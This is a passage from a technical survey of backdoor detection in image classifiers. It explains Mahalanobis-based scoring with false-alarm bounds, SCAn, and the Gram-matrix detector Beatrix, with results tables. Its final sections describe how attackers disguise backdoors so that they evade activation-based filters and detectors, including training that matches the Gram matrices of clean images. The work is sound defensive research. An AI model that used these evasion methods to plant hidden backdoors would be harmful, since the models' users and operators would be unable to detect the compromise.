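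The 5% false positive rate is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn, but a defender has only one. With 99 clean scores, about 44% of possible calibration sets give an actual rate above 5%, and the rate typically varies by about two percentage points either way. Bates and colleagues consider this average guarantee too weak for a company that will use one calibration set on many inputs, so they construct stricter p-values that hold for a given set with high probability.

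Ranking relies on exchangeability, which *ConfHit* (2026) states as the condition for a valid p-value. The clean scores and the new one are exchangeable if every ordering is equally likely, as when all the inputs are drawn independently from the same source. A new camera or a change of season can break exchangeability. If clean scores follow a bell curve and the new conditions raise them all by one standard deviation, a threshold set for 5% false alarms will flag 26% of clean inputs. *ConfHit* points to extensions that handle such shifts by weighting the calibration examples, but these require the defender to estimate how the inputs have changed.

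### A framework with a bound on false alarms

Xian and colleagues turn the whole problem into a hypothesis test. For a new input $X$ and a clean input $S$ drawn from the distribution $P_{\text{clean}}$, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: T(X) \sim T(S), \qquad H_1: T(X) \not\sim T(S)$$

Here $\sim$ means "has the same distribution as", and $T$ is anything the defender can compute from the input, such as its penultimate activations. The detector flags $X$ when a score $s(T(X))$ reaches a threshold. Many existing detectors work this way, including STRIP, which uses the model's predictions on blended images. The defender wants to maximise the true positive rate while keeping the false positive rate at or below $\alpha$.

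$H_1$ says only that the input is not clean, so, as Xian and colleagues point out, no theorem can promise a particular true positive rate without assumptions about the attack. Their general guarantee covers false alarms alone. The defender scores $n$ clean validation examples and picks the threshold $\lambda$ at which

$$\hat{F}_{\text{clean}}(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

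where $\hat{F}_{\text{clean}}(\lambda)$ is the share of validation scores no greater than $\lambda$. The square root is a safety margin. It comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of $n$ scores is likely to stray from the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the detector's false positive rate is then at most $\alpha$. The theorem requires the validation examples and future clean inputs to be independent draws from the same distribution, the scores to remain independent and continuous, and the margin to be smaller than $\alpha$.

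Unlike the simple ranking rule, this bound applies to the defender's actual validation set, but it requires a much stricter threshold. With Xian and colleagues' default of 1,000 clean examples, and with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both set to 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. Only about seven validation scores may therefore lie above the threshold, whereas ranking would flag an input with up to 49 clean scores as large as its own. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the guarantee needs more than 18,000 clean examples. With fewer, the method uses the highest validation score as its threshold.

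Xian and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from the same validation set that supplies the scores, which can break the independence their theorem needs. To address this, they split the clean data in two, estimate on one part, and look for a $\beta$ at which a statistical test finds no difference between the two parts' scores. This gave $\beta = 0.5$ for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The test could miss a real difference, so separate data for estimation and calibration would be safer. Still, the measured false positive rates followed the theoretical limit for all ten image attacks on both datasets.

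### The most powerful rule and its practical substitute

To derive the best possible score, Xian and colleagues do make assumptions about the attack. Clean data is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$. The model is a linear classifier that outputs the target class when $\theta^\top x > 0$. The trigger adds a fixed vector $\gamma$ of known length $c$ to the input. The attack then succeeds with probability

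$$\Phi\left(\frac{\gamma^\top \theta}{\sqrt{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a given $\theta$, this is largest when $\gamma$ points in the same direction as $\theta$, so the best trigger is $\gamma^* = c\,\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ and no other is as good. A defender who holds the model can work out $\gamma^*$, and therefore the distribution of triggered inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, then gives the rule with the highest true positive rate for any allowed false positive rate. It ranks each input $z$ by

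$$s(z) \propto \exp\left( z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - (z-\gamma^*)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\gamma^*) \right)$$

The exponent is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean mean minus the squared distance from the triggered mean. Expanding this gives $2\gamma^{*\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ minus a constant, so the optimal rule measures only how far an input has moved in the trigger's direction.

Deep networks are not linear, and real attackers may prefer an inconspicuous trigger to the most effective one. For practical use, Xian and colleagues therefore drop the second distance and keep the first. They compute it on the penultimate activations with the shrunk covariance:

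$$s(x) = (h(x)-m)^\top M_\beta^{-1} (h(x)-m)$$

The bound on false alarms still holds for this score, but the proof of optimality does not, and the score can miss far more triggered inputs than an optimal detector would. Suppose 512 activations are Gaussian and a trigger shifts them by a Mahalanobis distance of 4. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector that uses the direction of the shift catches 99% of triggered inputs. One that uses only the Mahalanobis distance catches about 13%, because the shift adds an average of only 16 to the squared distance, which on clean inputs has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32.

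### Results on 14 attacks

Xian and colleagues tested the score on ten image attacks, two text attacks and two attacks designed to defeat it. The table shows AUROC for the image attacks on an 18-layer network. "Distance" is a detector that uses straight-line distance, and "Mahalanobis" is the shrunk score.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: STRIP | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | GTSRB: STRIP | GTSRB: distance | GTSRB: Mahalanobis |
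|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Blend | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| TrojanNN | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| SIG (clean-label) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ISSBA | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
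| TaCT | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The Mahalanobis score matched or beat the other two in every row. The ISSBA and WaNet results on GTSRB resemble the two-neuron example. Straight-line distance had AUROCs of 0.22 and 0.31, so triggered inputs were usually closer to the clean data than clean inputs were. The Mahalanobis score, which accounts for covariance, separated the two almost perfectly.

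TaCT, the source-specific attack, was the hardest to detect on both datasets. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.71 would mean catching about 19% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%. TaCT may be hard to detect partly because the score uses one mean for all classes and ignores the model's prediction. A triggered stop sign whose activations still resemble those of a stop sign therefore gets a normal score, even though the model classifies it as something else.

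Shrinkage made some attacks harder to detect here too. Xian and colleagues describe the effect of $\beta$ as minimal, which is fair for most attacks, but on GTSRB, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.6 lowered AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67 for TaCT and from 0.83 to 0.71 for SIG. A defender who chooses $\beta$ using only clean data would not see this loss. The amount of poisoning mattered less. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.3% of the training data instead of 5% lowered AUROC from 0.94 to 0.88 for WaNet and left it at 0.99 for BadNets.

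Both tailored attacks penalise differences between clean and triggered activations during training. One is LIRA, and the other, which Xian and colleagues built themselves, measures these differences with the Mahalanobis distance. On GTSRB, the detector's AUROC was 0.86 against LIRA and 0.82 against the other attack. On text, the score outperformed STRIP against both attacks.

### Do the activations have to be Gaussian?

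Ma and colleagues argue that Gaussian (bell-curve) models don't fit the activations of backdoored networks. In a study of dynamic backdoors, they tested individual activations with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of numbers could plausibly come from a Gaussian. About 60% of the activations failed at the 95% confidence level, whereas only about 5% would fail by chance if they were all Gaussian. Müller and Hein also found far more extreme values in several clean models than a Gaussian would produce. Neither finding shows how much the mismatch affects detection, and with enough data the Shapiro–Wilk test rejects even harmless departures from a Gaussian.

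Mahalanobis scoring can control false alarms even when activations are not Gaussian, because the defender can still compute and rank the distances, and neither the conformal p-value nor Xian and colleagues' bound assumes a Gaussian distribution. However, non-Gaussian activations can reduce detection power. A Mahalanobis threshold always encloses an ellipsoid around the mean. If the clean activations lie along a curve or include many extreme values, the ellipsoid must be large enough to contain them, and triggered inputs can fall in the empty space inside it.

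The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Ma and colleagues modified their own detector, Beatrix, to use a Mahalanobis distance when deciding which classes are targets. Against dynamic triggers, the change lowered F1 from 91.1% to 75.0% on GTSRB and from 90.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 figure rests on only ten backdoored models. Xian and colleagues' score ranked inputs with dynamic triggers almost perfectly on both datasets. The two results don't contradict each other, because Xian and colleagues' score judges single inputs and the attacks may have differed in their settings. Together they suggest that a detector with a poor Gaussian fit needs careful testing but can still be worth considering.

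### Why SCAn has to wait for more attacks

SCAn also uses a Gaussian model, but it asks whether a whole class contains two groups. Ma and colleagues show that its likelihood-ratio statistic reduces to a weighted Mahalanobis distance. Suppose a class contains $n_1$ clean inputs with mean $u_1$ and $n_2$ triggered ones with mean $u_2$, both with covariance $S$. With $N = n_1 + n_2$, the mean of the whole class is

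$$u_0 = \frac{n_1 u_1 + n_2 u_2}{N}$$

For each input, SCAn takes the squared distance to $u_0$ and subtracts the squared distance to the mean of the input's own group. Write $\Delta^2 = (u_1-u_2)^\top S^{-1}(u_1-u_2)$ for the squared distance between the groups. The overall mean lies a fraction $n_2/N$ of the way from the clean mean to the triggered one, so each clean input contributes $(n_2/N)^2\Delta^2$ on average and each triggered input contributes $(n_1/N)^2\Delta^2$. The total is

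$$n_1\left(\frac{n_2}{N}\right)^2\Delta^2 + n_2\left(\frac{n_1}{N}\right)^2\Delta^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}\,\Delta^2$$

With 1,000 clean inputs in the class, the weight $n_1n_2/N$ is about 1 for a single triggered input and about 48 for 50 of them. One triggered input therefore adds no more to the statistic than a single clean outlier at the same distance, so SCAn can't distinguish them. As more triggered inputs arrive, the total grows almost in proportion to their number, while unrelated clean outliers don't gather around a common second mean. Tang and colleagues estimate that the method needs roughly 50 triggered inputs. The formula doesn't produce that figure, but it explains why the method needs a number of that order.

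SCAn has trouble with triggers that barely move the average. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ nearly coincide, $\Delta^2$ is close to zero, so waiting for more inputs helps little. In Ma and colleagues' tests of live detection on CIFAR-10, SCAn caught 91.0% of inputs with universal triggers but only 28.6% of those with dynamic triggers. SCAn is also slow because it repeats the test for every new image. On GTSRB, it took 13.58 seconds per image, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP.

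## How does Beatrix use Gram matrices?

Ma and colleagues built the detector Beatrix to catch the triggers that SCAn tends to miss. For each image, Beatrix computes a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places. It then checks whether those values are normal for the class the model predicted.

### Which channels are active together

A convolutional layer with $n$ channels and $m$ positions gives an $n \times m$ matrix of activations $v$, with one row per channel. Its Gram matrix is

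$$G = vv^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{ik} v_{jk}$$

The Gram matrix entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is the product of their activations at each position, summed over all positions. It is large when both channels have high values in the same places. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes it as how often two features appear together. Each diagonal entry is the sum of one channel's squared activations.

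Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. On a clean image the channels hold (1, 2) and (2, 1), and on a triggered image they hold (1, 2) and (1, 2). The Gram matrices are

$$G_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{triggered}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each channel averages 1.5 on both images, so a detector that used only channel averages would find no difference. The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are also the same for both images, but the off-diagonal entry rises from 4 to 5 because both channels peak at the same position on the triggered image.

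The matrix doesn't record where in the image the activity occurs. If you rearrange the positions in the same way for every channel, $G$ stays the same. This makes it useful for copying artistic style. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) started with random noise and adjusted it until its Gram matrices matched those of a painting and its ordinary activations were close to those of a photograph. This produced a view of Tübingen with the colours and brushwork of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but not its layout. A backdoor detector that uses Gram matrices should therefore respond similarly to a sticker wherever it appears, but may miss a normal feature in an abnormal place.

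### The detector that Beatrix adapts

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) use the same matrices to detect images unlike the training data. For each class, they record the lowest and highest values of each Gram matrix entry across the training images. For a new image, they measure how far each entry falls outside the predicted class's range, as a fraction of the nearer limit. They then divide each layer's total deviation by its typical value on clean data and add up the results across all layers.

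They also extended the Gram matrix to higher orders:

$$G^p = \left( v^p (v^p)^\top \right)^{1/p}$$

The power and the root apply to each number separately. Raising activations to a power gives more weight to the largest ones, and the root brings the result back to a similar scale. In the two-channel example, the trigger raises the off-diagonal entry by 25% at $p = 1$, by 46% at $p = 2$ (from 2.83 to 4.12) and by 68% at $p = 4$ (from 2.38 to 4.00). If no activation is negative, the entry approaches the largest product at any single position as $p$ grows, which is 2 for the clean image and 4 for the triggered one. Higher orders should help detect a small patch that makes two channels respond strongly at one spot and changes little elsewhere. They add nothing in a layer with only one number per channel, because the root undoes the power.

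On Lee and colleagues' house-number test, the Gram detector caught 97.6% of the house numbers, slightly more than their Mahalanobis detector, and Sastry and Oore didn't need abnormal images for tuning. It was much weaker on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, such as the animals and objects of CIFAR-100. This is a concern for backdoor detection because a stop sign with a sticker looks far more like the training data than a house number does.

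The method still performs well in its original use, detecting unfamiliar images. *ICONIC-444* (2026) compared detectors on a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images, and the method was the best in every category of unfamiliar image. The dataset may have favoured it, because the photographs show single objects under controlled conditions and vary little.

### How Beatrix scores an input

Ma and colleagues point out that Sastry and Oore's detector assumes plenty of clean data, but a backdoor defender usually has few clean images and can't be sure they are all free of invisible triggers. Their detector, Beatrix, keeps the Gram matrices but uses a different method to determine what is normal.

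1. Run each clean reference image through the model and record its activations $v$ at one chosen layer.
2. Compute $G^p$ for every order $p$ from 1 to $P$. The matrices are symmetric, so keep only the entries on and above the diagonal, and join them into one list $s$ of $\frac{1}{2}n(n+1)P$ numbers.
3. For each class and each entry $j$, compute the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) over the clean images. The normal band runs from $\ell_j = \text{median}_j - k \cdot \text{MAD}_j$ to $u_j = \text{median}_j + k \cdot \text{MAD}_j$, with $k = 10$.
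4. For a new input, compute the same list and compare each entry with the band for the predicted class:

$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_j \leq s_j \leq u_j \\ (\ell_j - s_j)/\ell_j & \text{if } s_j < \ell_j \\ (s_j - u_j)/u_j & \text{if } s_j > u_j \end{cases}$$

5. Average the $\delta_j$ over all entries to get the anomaly score, and flag the input if the score is above a threshold set on held-back clean images.

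The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their own median. Suppose an entry has the values 3.9, 3.95, 4, 4.05 and 9 on five reference images. The median is 4, the distances are 0.1, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 5, and the MAD is 0.05. The normal band is 3.5 to 4.5. The triggered image's value of 5 is above the band, and its deviation is (5 − 4.5)/4.5, or about 0.11. If the two diagonal entries are normal and $P = 1$, the image's score is a third of that, about 0.04.

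The outlier of 9 has almost no effect on this band. But under Sastry and Oore's rule, the normal range would run from 3.9 to 9, and the triggered image would pass as normal. A band based on the mean and standard deviation would be no better, because the 9 raises the mean to about 5 and the standard deviation to about 2.

Beatrix treats each entry separately because estimating how the entries vary together is impractical. A layer with 512 channels gives 525,312 entries when $P = 4$, which is too many to estimate a covariance matrix from 30 images. Ma and colleagues argue that treating entries separately does little harm, because each entry already describes a relationship between two channels. But an input gets a score of zero if every entry is within its band, even if clean images never produce that combination of entries.

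The bands are also very wide. If an entry followed a bell curve, 10 MADs would be 6.7 standard deviations, and practically no clean input would fall outside the band. The score therefore ignores moderate differences, however many there are, and depends on entries that are far from their typical values.

The score can also be more sensitive to high Gram entries than to low ones. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero, so their Gram entries can't be negative. If an entry's MAD is more than a tenth of its median, the bottom of its band is below zero, and the entry can never be too low. When an entry can be too low, its deviation is at most 1, while the deviation of an entry that is too high has no upper limit. With such activations, Beatrix mostly detects channels that are active together more than usual, and is less sensitive to pairs that have stopped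 being active together.

### When the averages agree

The two-channel example works because a Gram matrix combines averages with covariances. For a single image,

$$\frac{1}{m} G = \bar{v}\bar{v}^\top + C$$

where $\bar{v}$ holds the channel averages and $C$ is the covariance between channels across positions. In the example, the averages contribute 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to the off-diagonal entry of both images. The covariance contributes −0.25 on the clean image and +0.25 on the triggered one.

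Ma and colleagues apply the same identity to whole groups of inputs. If clean activations have mean $u_1$ and covariance $S_1$, and triggered ones have mean $u_2$ and covariance $S_2$, then the expected Gram matrices differ by

$$u_1u_1^\top - u_2u_2^\top + S_1 - S_2$$

When $u_1 = u_2$, SCAn has nothing left to detect, but the Gram matrices can still differ if the covariances do.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a difference will show up, because the terms can cancel. For example, a channel with activations (1, 1) and one with activations (0, 1.41) have different averages, but both have a sum of squares of about 2. Higher orders can distinguish these channels, since their entries at $p = 2$ are 1.41 and 2. No order can detect a change that reverses the sign of every activation. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out this weakness in ordinary Gram matrices, but such a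 reversal can't happen after a ReLU. Even when the expected matrices differ, individual inputs may vary too much for a detector to separate them.

Ma and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10, using a model with a dynamic backdoor. They plotted the target class along the two directions of greatest variation. The ordinary activations of clean and triggered images were thoroughly mixed, but their Gram features formed distinguishable groups.

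### Finding the target classes

After scoring a batch of inputs, Beatrix can also look for the target classes, which Ma and colleagues call infected. They use this offline stage to filter out false alarms. The scores divide each class's inputs into a flagged group and an unflagged group. In a target class, most of the flagged inputs should be triggered ones, and their activations should differ clearly from the rest. In a clean class, all flagged inputs are false alarms.

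To compare the two groups without assuming bell curves, Ma and colleagues use a version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel $k(x, y)$, a function that measures how similar two inputs' activations are. For groups with distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\text{MMD}^2(P, Q) = E[k(x, x')] + E[k(y, y')] - 2E[k(x, y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The MMD is large when inputs resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group. If the two distributions are identical, the terms cancel and it is zero.

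The kernel determines which differences between two groups the MMD can detect. With $k(x, y) = x^\top y$, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the two means. If half of the values in one group are −1 and half are 1, while every value in the other group is 0, both means are 0 and so is the MMD. The Gaussian kernel $k(x, y) = \exp(-\beta \lVert x - y \rVert^2)$, with $\beta = 1$, gives a squared MMD of 0.77 for the same groups. Ma and colleagues recommend it as a common choice because it accounts for moments of every order.

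Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that the squared difference between two images' Gram matrices is, up to a constant factor, a squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with the kernel $(x^\top y)^2$, where each position in the image counts as one data point. An ordinary Gram matrix therefore summarises the distribution of an image's features, but only through averages of products of two activations.

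The version of MMD in Beatrix comes from Danafar, Rancoita and colleagues (2013), in *Testing Hypotheses by Regularized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. It subtracts two penalties:

$$\text{RMMD}(P, Q) = \text{MMD}^2(P, Q) - \lambda_P E[k(x, x')] - \lambda_Q E[k(y, y')]$$

When two samples come from the same distribution, the ordinary MMD statistic follows a complicated distribution that testers must approximate. The penalties make the statistic roughly normal in large samples. Danafar and colleagues also found that the resulting test detected more real differences in small samples, which helps Beatrix because flagged groups are often small.

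Danafar and colleagues derive that power is greatest when both constants are 1. The similarities within each group then cancel, leaving $-2E[k(x, y)]$. A class with widely scattered activations can therefore get a high value even if both groups come from the same distribution. Beatrix also uses its own scores to form the two groups, so the flagged inputs in a clean class are the ones that looked strangest, and they will probably differ somewhat from the rest.

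Comparing classes with one another helps with both problems, since clean classes are subject to them too. If $R_t$ is the RMMD of class $t$, its anomaly index is

$$R_t^* = \frac{|R_t - \text{median}(R)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}(R)}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when values follow a bell curve. Beatrix flags a class if its index is at least $e^2$, or about 7.4, the same limit that SCAn uses.

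The index works only if most classes are clean. Ma and colleagues also tested an attack that makes the model classify triggered images from each class as the next class, so that all classes are targets and none stands out. Most of the RMMD values were still much higher than those of clean classes in other models, but a defender would need a model with clean classes to make that comparison.

### Results on images

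The main tests used Nguyen and Tran's dynamic triggers, which succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on four image datasets. The defender had 30 clean images per class. To compare Beatrix with other methods, Ma and colleagues trained one backdoored model for each possible target class, 43 on GTSRB and 10 on CIFAR-10. They also trained models with four patterns of universal trigger, 172 on GTSRB and 40 on CIFAR-10. The table shows F1 for judging single inputs, half of them triggered, and for finding target classes. SentiNet, one of the other methods, finds the part of an image that most influences the prediction and pastes it onto other images.

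| Task | Method | GTSRB: universal | GTSRB: dynamic | CIFAR-10: universal | CIFAR-10: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | STRIP | 91.9% | 29.7% | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| Single inputs | SentiNet | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Single inputs | SCAn | 91.4% | 75.3% | 93.5% | 33.0% |
| Single inputs | Beatrix | 98.1% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Target classes | Neural Cleanse | 75.4% | 12.4% | 66.7% | 30.8% |
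| Target classes | Activation Clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| Target classes | SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Target classes | Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

Beatrix's advantage is small against universal triggers and very large against dynamic ones. In their abstract, Ma and colleagues report an F1 of 91.1% against dynamic backdoors, compared with 36.9% for the state of the art. Both figures are for finding target classes on GTSRB, and the rival is SCAn. MNTD scored 69.4% on the same dataset, but it isn't fairly comparable because it only judges whether a whole model has a backdoor. For screening inputs one at a time, the relevant figures are 99.8% and 97.2%. The closest rival for that task on GTSRB was again SCAn, not STRIP, at 75.3%.

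The published recall and precision imply that Beatrix wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean images on GTSRB but 4.8% on CIFAR-10, a difference the F1 scores don't show. In the search for target classes, it found 41 of the 43 targets on GTSRB and wrongly flagged 6 of the 1,806 clean classes. On CIFAR-10 it found all 10 targets and wrongly flagged 2 of the 90 clean classes. If the anomaly index of clean classes followed a bell curve, it would almost never exceed the threshold of 7.4, so these false flags mean the threshold is less strict than it looks. With only ten classes, the median and MAD used to compute the index are also rough estimates.

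Ma and colleagues also replaced the median and MAD with the mean and variance. F1 on single inputs with dynamic triggers fell from 99.8% to 96.6% on GTSRB and from 97.2% to 86.0% on CIFAR-10. The MAD clearly helps, but even the weaker version did far better than STRIP. The experiment doesn't show how much the Gram matrices themselves contribute, because every version used them. Testing the same bands on ordinary activations would have helped answer that.

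Beatrix also did well against several other image attacks:

- It reached an F1 of 98.7% on single inputs with ISSBA's invisible triggers, while STRIP reached 24.6%.
- At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 98.5% of traffic signs whose trigger was a realistic reflection.
- At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 89.9% of images warped by WaNet.
- It caught 92.1%, also at 5%, when the trigger was a mixture of an aeroplane and a car and the target class was "bird".

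The last of these has a trigger made entirely of features that the model has learned from clean data. But it is an easier case than the tennis ball that makes a model answer "tennis ball", because clean pictures of birds don't normally contain aeroplanes or cars.

BadEncoder challenges Beatrix more directly by altering a pretrained image encoder, a network that supplies activations to other classifiers, so that triggered images get activations similar to those of the target class. Beatrix still caught at least 99.8% of triggered images on two such encoders, with 1% false positives. Evidently, activations can be similar by one measure while their Gram features differ. Ma and colleagues evaded Beatrix more successfully when they trained a model to match the Gram matrices directly, although strong versions of that attack also damaged the model. Detection rates were generally lower on text and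 speech.

Later studies by other researchers have found more gaps. *SCR* (2026) compares methods for screening training data. The strongest existing method on CIFAR-100 was a variant called SAM-Beatrix, but its detection rate for poisoned samples was on average 31 percentage points lower than that of the paper's own filter. On every dataset, each existing method failed against at least one attack. Against the attack in *Checkerboard* (2026), Beatrix gave the target class an anomaly index of only 1.30 on CIFAR-10, far below the threshold. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted Beatrix to models that label every pixel of an image, where its recall reached only 0.55.

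### How many orders, and at what cost?

Ma and colleagues first tested Beatrix on the four datasets with orders up to $P = 9$. They then varied $P$ and measured the false positive rate at fixed true positive rates. The false positive rate stopped improving at about $P = 4$, which they used from then on. Sastry and Oore went up to order 10, though most of their improvement also came from the first few orders.

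Computing more orders raised the time per image from 8.9 microseconds at $P = 1$ to 78.5 at $P = 9$. At $P = 4$, Beatrix took 35 microseconds on a single graphics card, less than a thousandth of STRIP's time. This figure excludes the time needed to compute the bands from clean data, which Ma and colleagues describe as the main overhead, but the defender computes them only once. It also appears to exclude running the image through the model, which an operator has to do anyway to get a prediction. So 35 microseconds is a reasonable estimate of the extra time per image, but not of the total.

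Memory can be a bigger constraint than time. With 512 channels and $P = 4$, storing the upper and lower limits for GTSRB's 43 classes takes about 45 million numbers, and the total grows with the number of classes and the square of the number of channels. For their own detector, Sastry and Oore tried storing the sum of each row of the Gram matrix instead of every entry, which would reduce the 45 million numbers here to about 176,000. This changed their results on unfamiliar images by less than half a percentage point.

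## What happens when an attacker hides the difference?

An attacker who expects the defender to compare activations can try to make triggered inputs produce ordinary activations. How well this works depends mainly on what the attacker controls. When a company trains its own classifier on collected data, an attacker who slips images into a public dataset controls a small share of the training data but not the training itself. A company that downloads a finished classifier is exposed to an attacker who ran the whole training process and could shape the model's activations directly.

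An attacker who controls training can hide the difference much more easily. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained models so that clean and triggered images had overlapping activations while the backdoor kept working. They ran two training-set filters on the poisoned data, using two kinds of network on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. One of them, Spectral Signatures, left at most 2.4% of the poisoned samples when the backdoor was ordinary, but between 46.9% and 68.5% when it was disguised. Models retrained on the filtered data from the disguised backdoor still put at least 89.9% of triggered images in the target class.

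On GTSRB, the filter did worse than chance. It deleted about 69% of the target class, so random deletion would have left about 31% of the poisoned samples. The filter left 54.4% with one network and 68.5% with the other. The disguised samples looked more normal than the clean ones. Activation Clustering did little better. The agreement between its clusters and the true division (where 0 is random and 1 is perfect) fell from at least 0.979 to between 0.001 and 0.642.

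The test is a little artificial, because an attacker who hands over a finished model needn't hand over the poisoned data too, but it shows how the disguise changes the model. A defender can often remove an ordinary backdoor by cutting out the few neurons that respond mainly to the trigger. In Tan and Shokri's disguised CIFAR-10 model, the backdoor relied on neurons that the model also needed to classify ordinary images. Cutting out enough of them to remove the backdoor lowered accuracy to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

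### Hiding with poisoned data alone

It remained unclear whether an attacker who doesn't control the training process could also hide the difference. Qi and colleagues found separate clusters under all six existing attacks they examined, but then built two new attacks that largely removed the separation. The poisoned data in these attacks pushes the model to combine the trigger with the content of the image rather than rely on the trigger alone, so the trigger no longer dominates the activations. The poisoned samples also vary more, so they don't form a compact group.

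One attack adapts the blended trigger and the other adapts the patch. The table compares each with its ordinary counterpart on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Blended: ordinary | Blended: adaptive | Patch: ordinary | Patch: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples removed by Spectral Signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Removed by Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Removed by SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
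| Removed by SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Silhouette score | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Attack success with no filter | 89.0% | 76.5% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining | 5.7% | 69.0% | 0.8% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE's results are the most informative because it had removed nearly all the poisoned samples under every earlier attack. The new attacks lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point compared with a model trained on unpoisoned data, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal them. Backdoor training therefore often, but not necessarily, makes poisoned and clean samples separable in the model's latent space.

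Hiding the difference weakens the attack, most clearly with the blended trigger. As Qi and colleagues pushed the model harder not to rely on the trigger, the share of poisoned samples that SPECTRE removed fell from 67.3% to zero, but attack success also fell from 89.0% to 74.1%. Pushing harder still lowered success to 56.5% with no further benefit. The attacker also can't use much poisoned data. At about 1,000 poisoned samples, the poison becomes less well hidden because the trigger is common enough for the model to learn a strong response to it anyway. However, using very little data isn't enough to hide an ordinary blended attack, since SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poisoned samples when there were only 50.

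Even in the successful cases, Qi and colleagues could still distinguish poisoned samples from clean ones by fitting the best dividing line with full knowledge of which were poisoned. The two groups were much closer together than before, but the paper leaves open whether poisoned data alone can ever remove the difference completely.

All four methods in the table filter training sets, so these results don't directly measure detection in live use. The new attacks keep working despite the disguise because they use a stronger trigger on the deployed model than in the training data. The poisoned inputs a live detector checks therefore carry a stronger signal than the samples the filters missed, which may be why Xian and colleagues' Mahalanobis score ranked inputs from the same two attacks fairly well.

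### Beatrix against an attacker who controls training

Ma and colleagues ran the more demanding test of live detection by attacking their own detector, Beatrix. Their attacker knows how Beatrix works and trains the model so that triggered images have Gram matrices like those of clean images from the target class. They tried five strengths of this disguise. The strongest reduced the models' accuracy to chance. For the other four, the table shows the share of triggered images that Beatrix caught at two false positive rates.

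| Dataset | Disguise | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Weakest | 92.7% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Second | 91.8% | 96.2% | 94.3% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Third | 89.8% | 94.6% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fourth | 69.5% | 85.1% | 40.5% | 14.0% |
| GTSRB | Weakest | 98.5% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
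| GTSRB | Second | 98.1% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| GTSRB | Third | 93.8% | 95.2% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB | Fourth | 79.7% | 89.1% | 92.4% | 81.0% |

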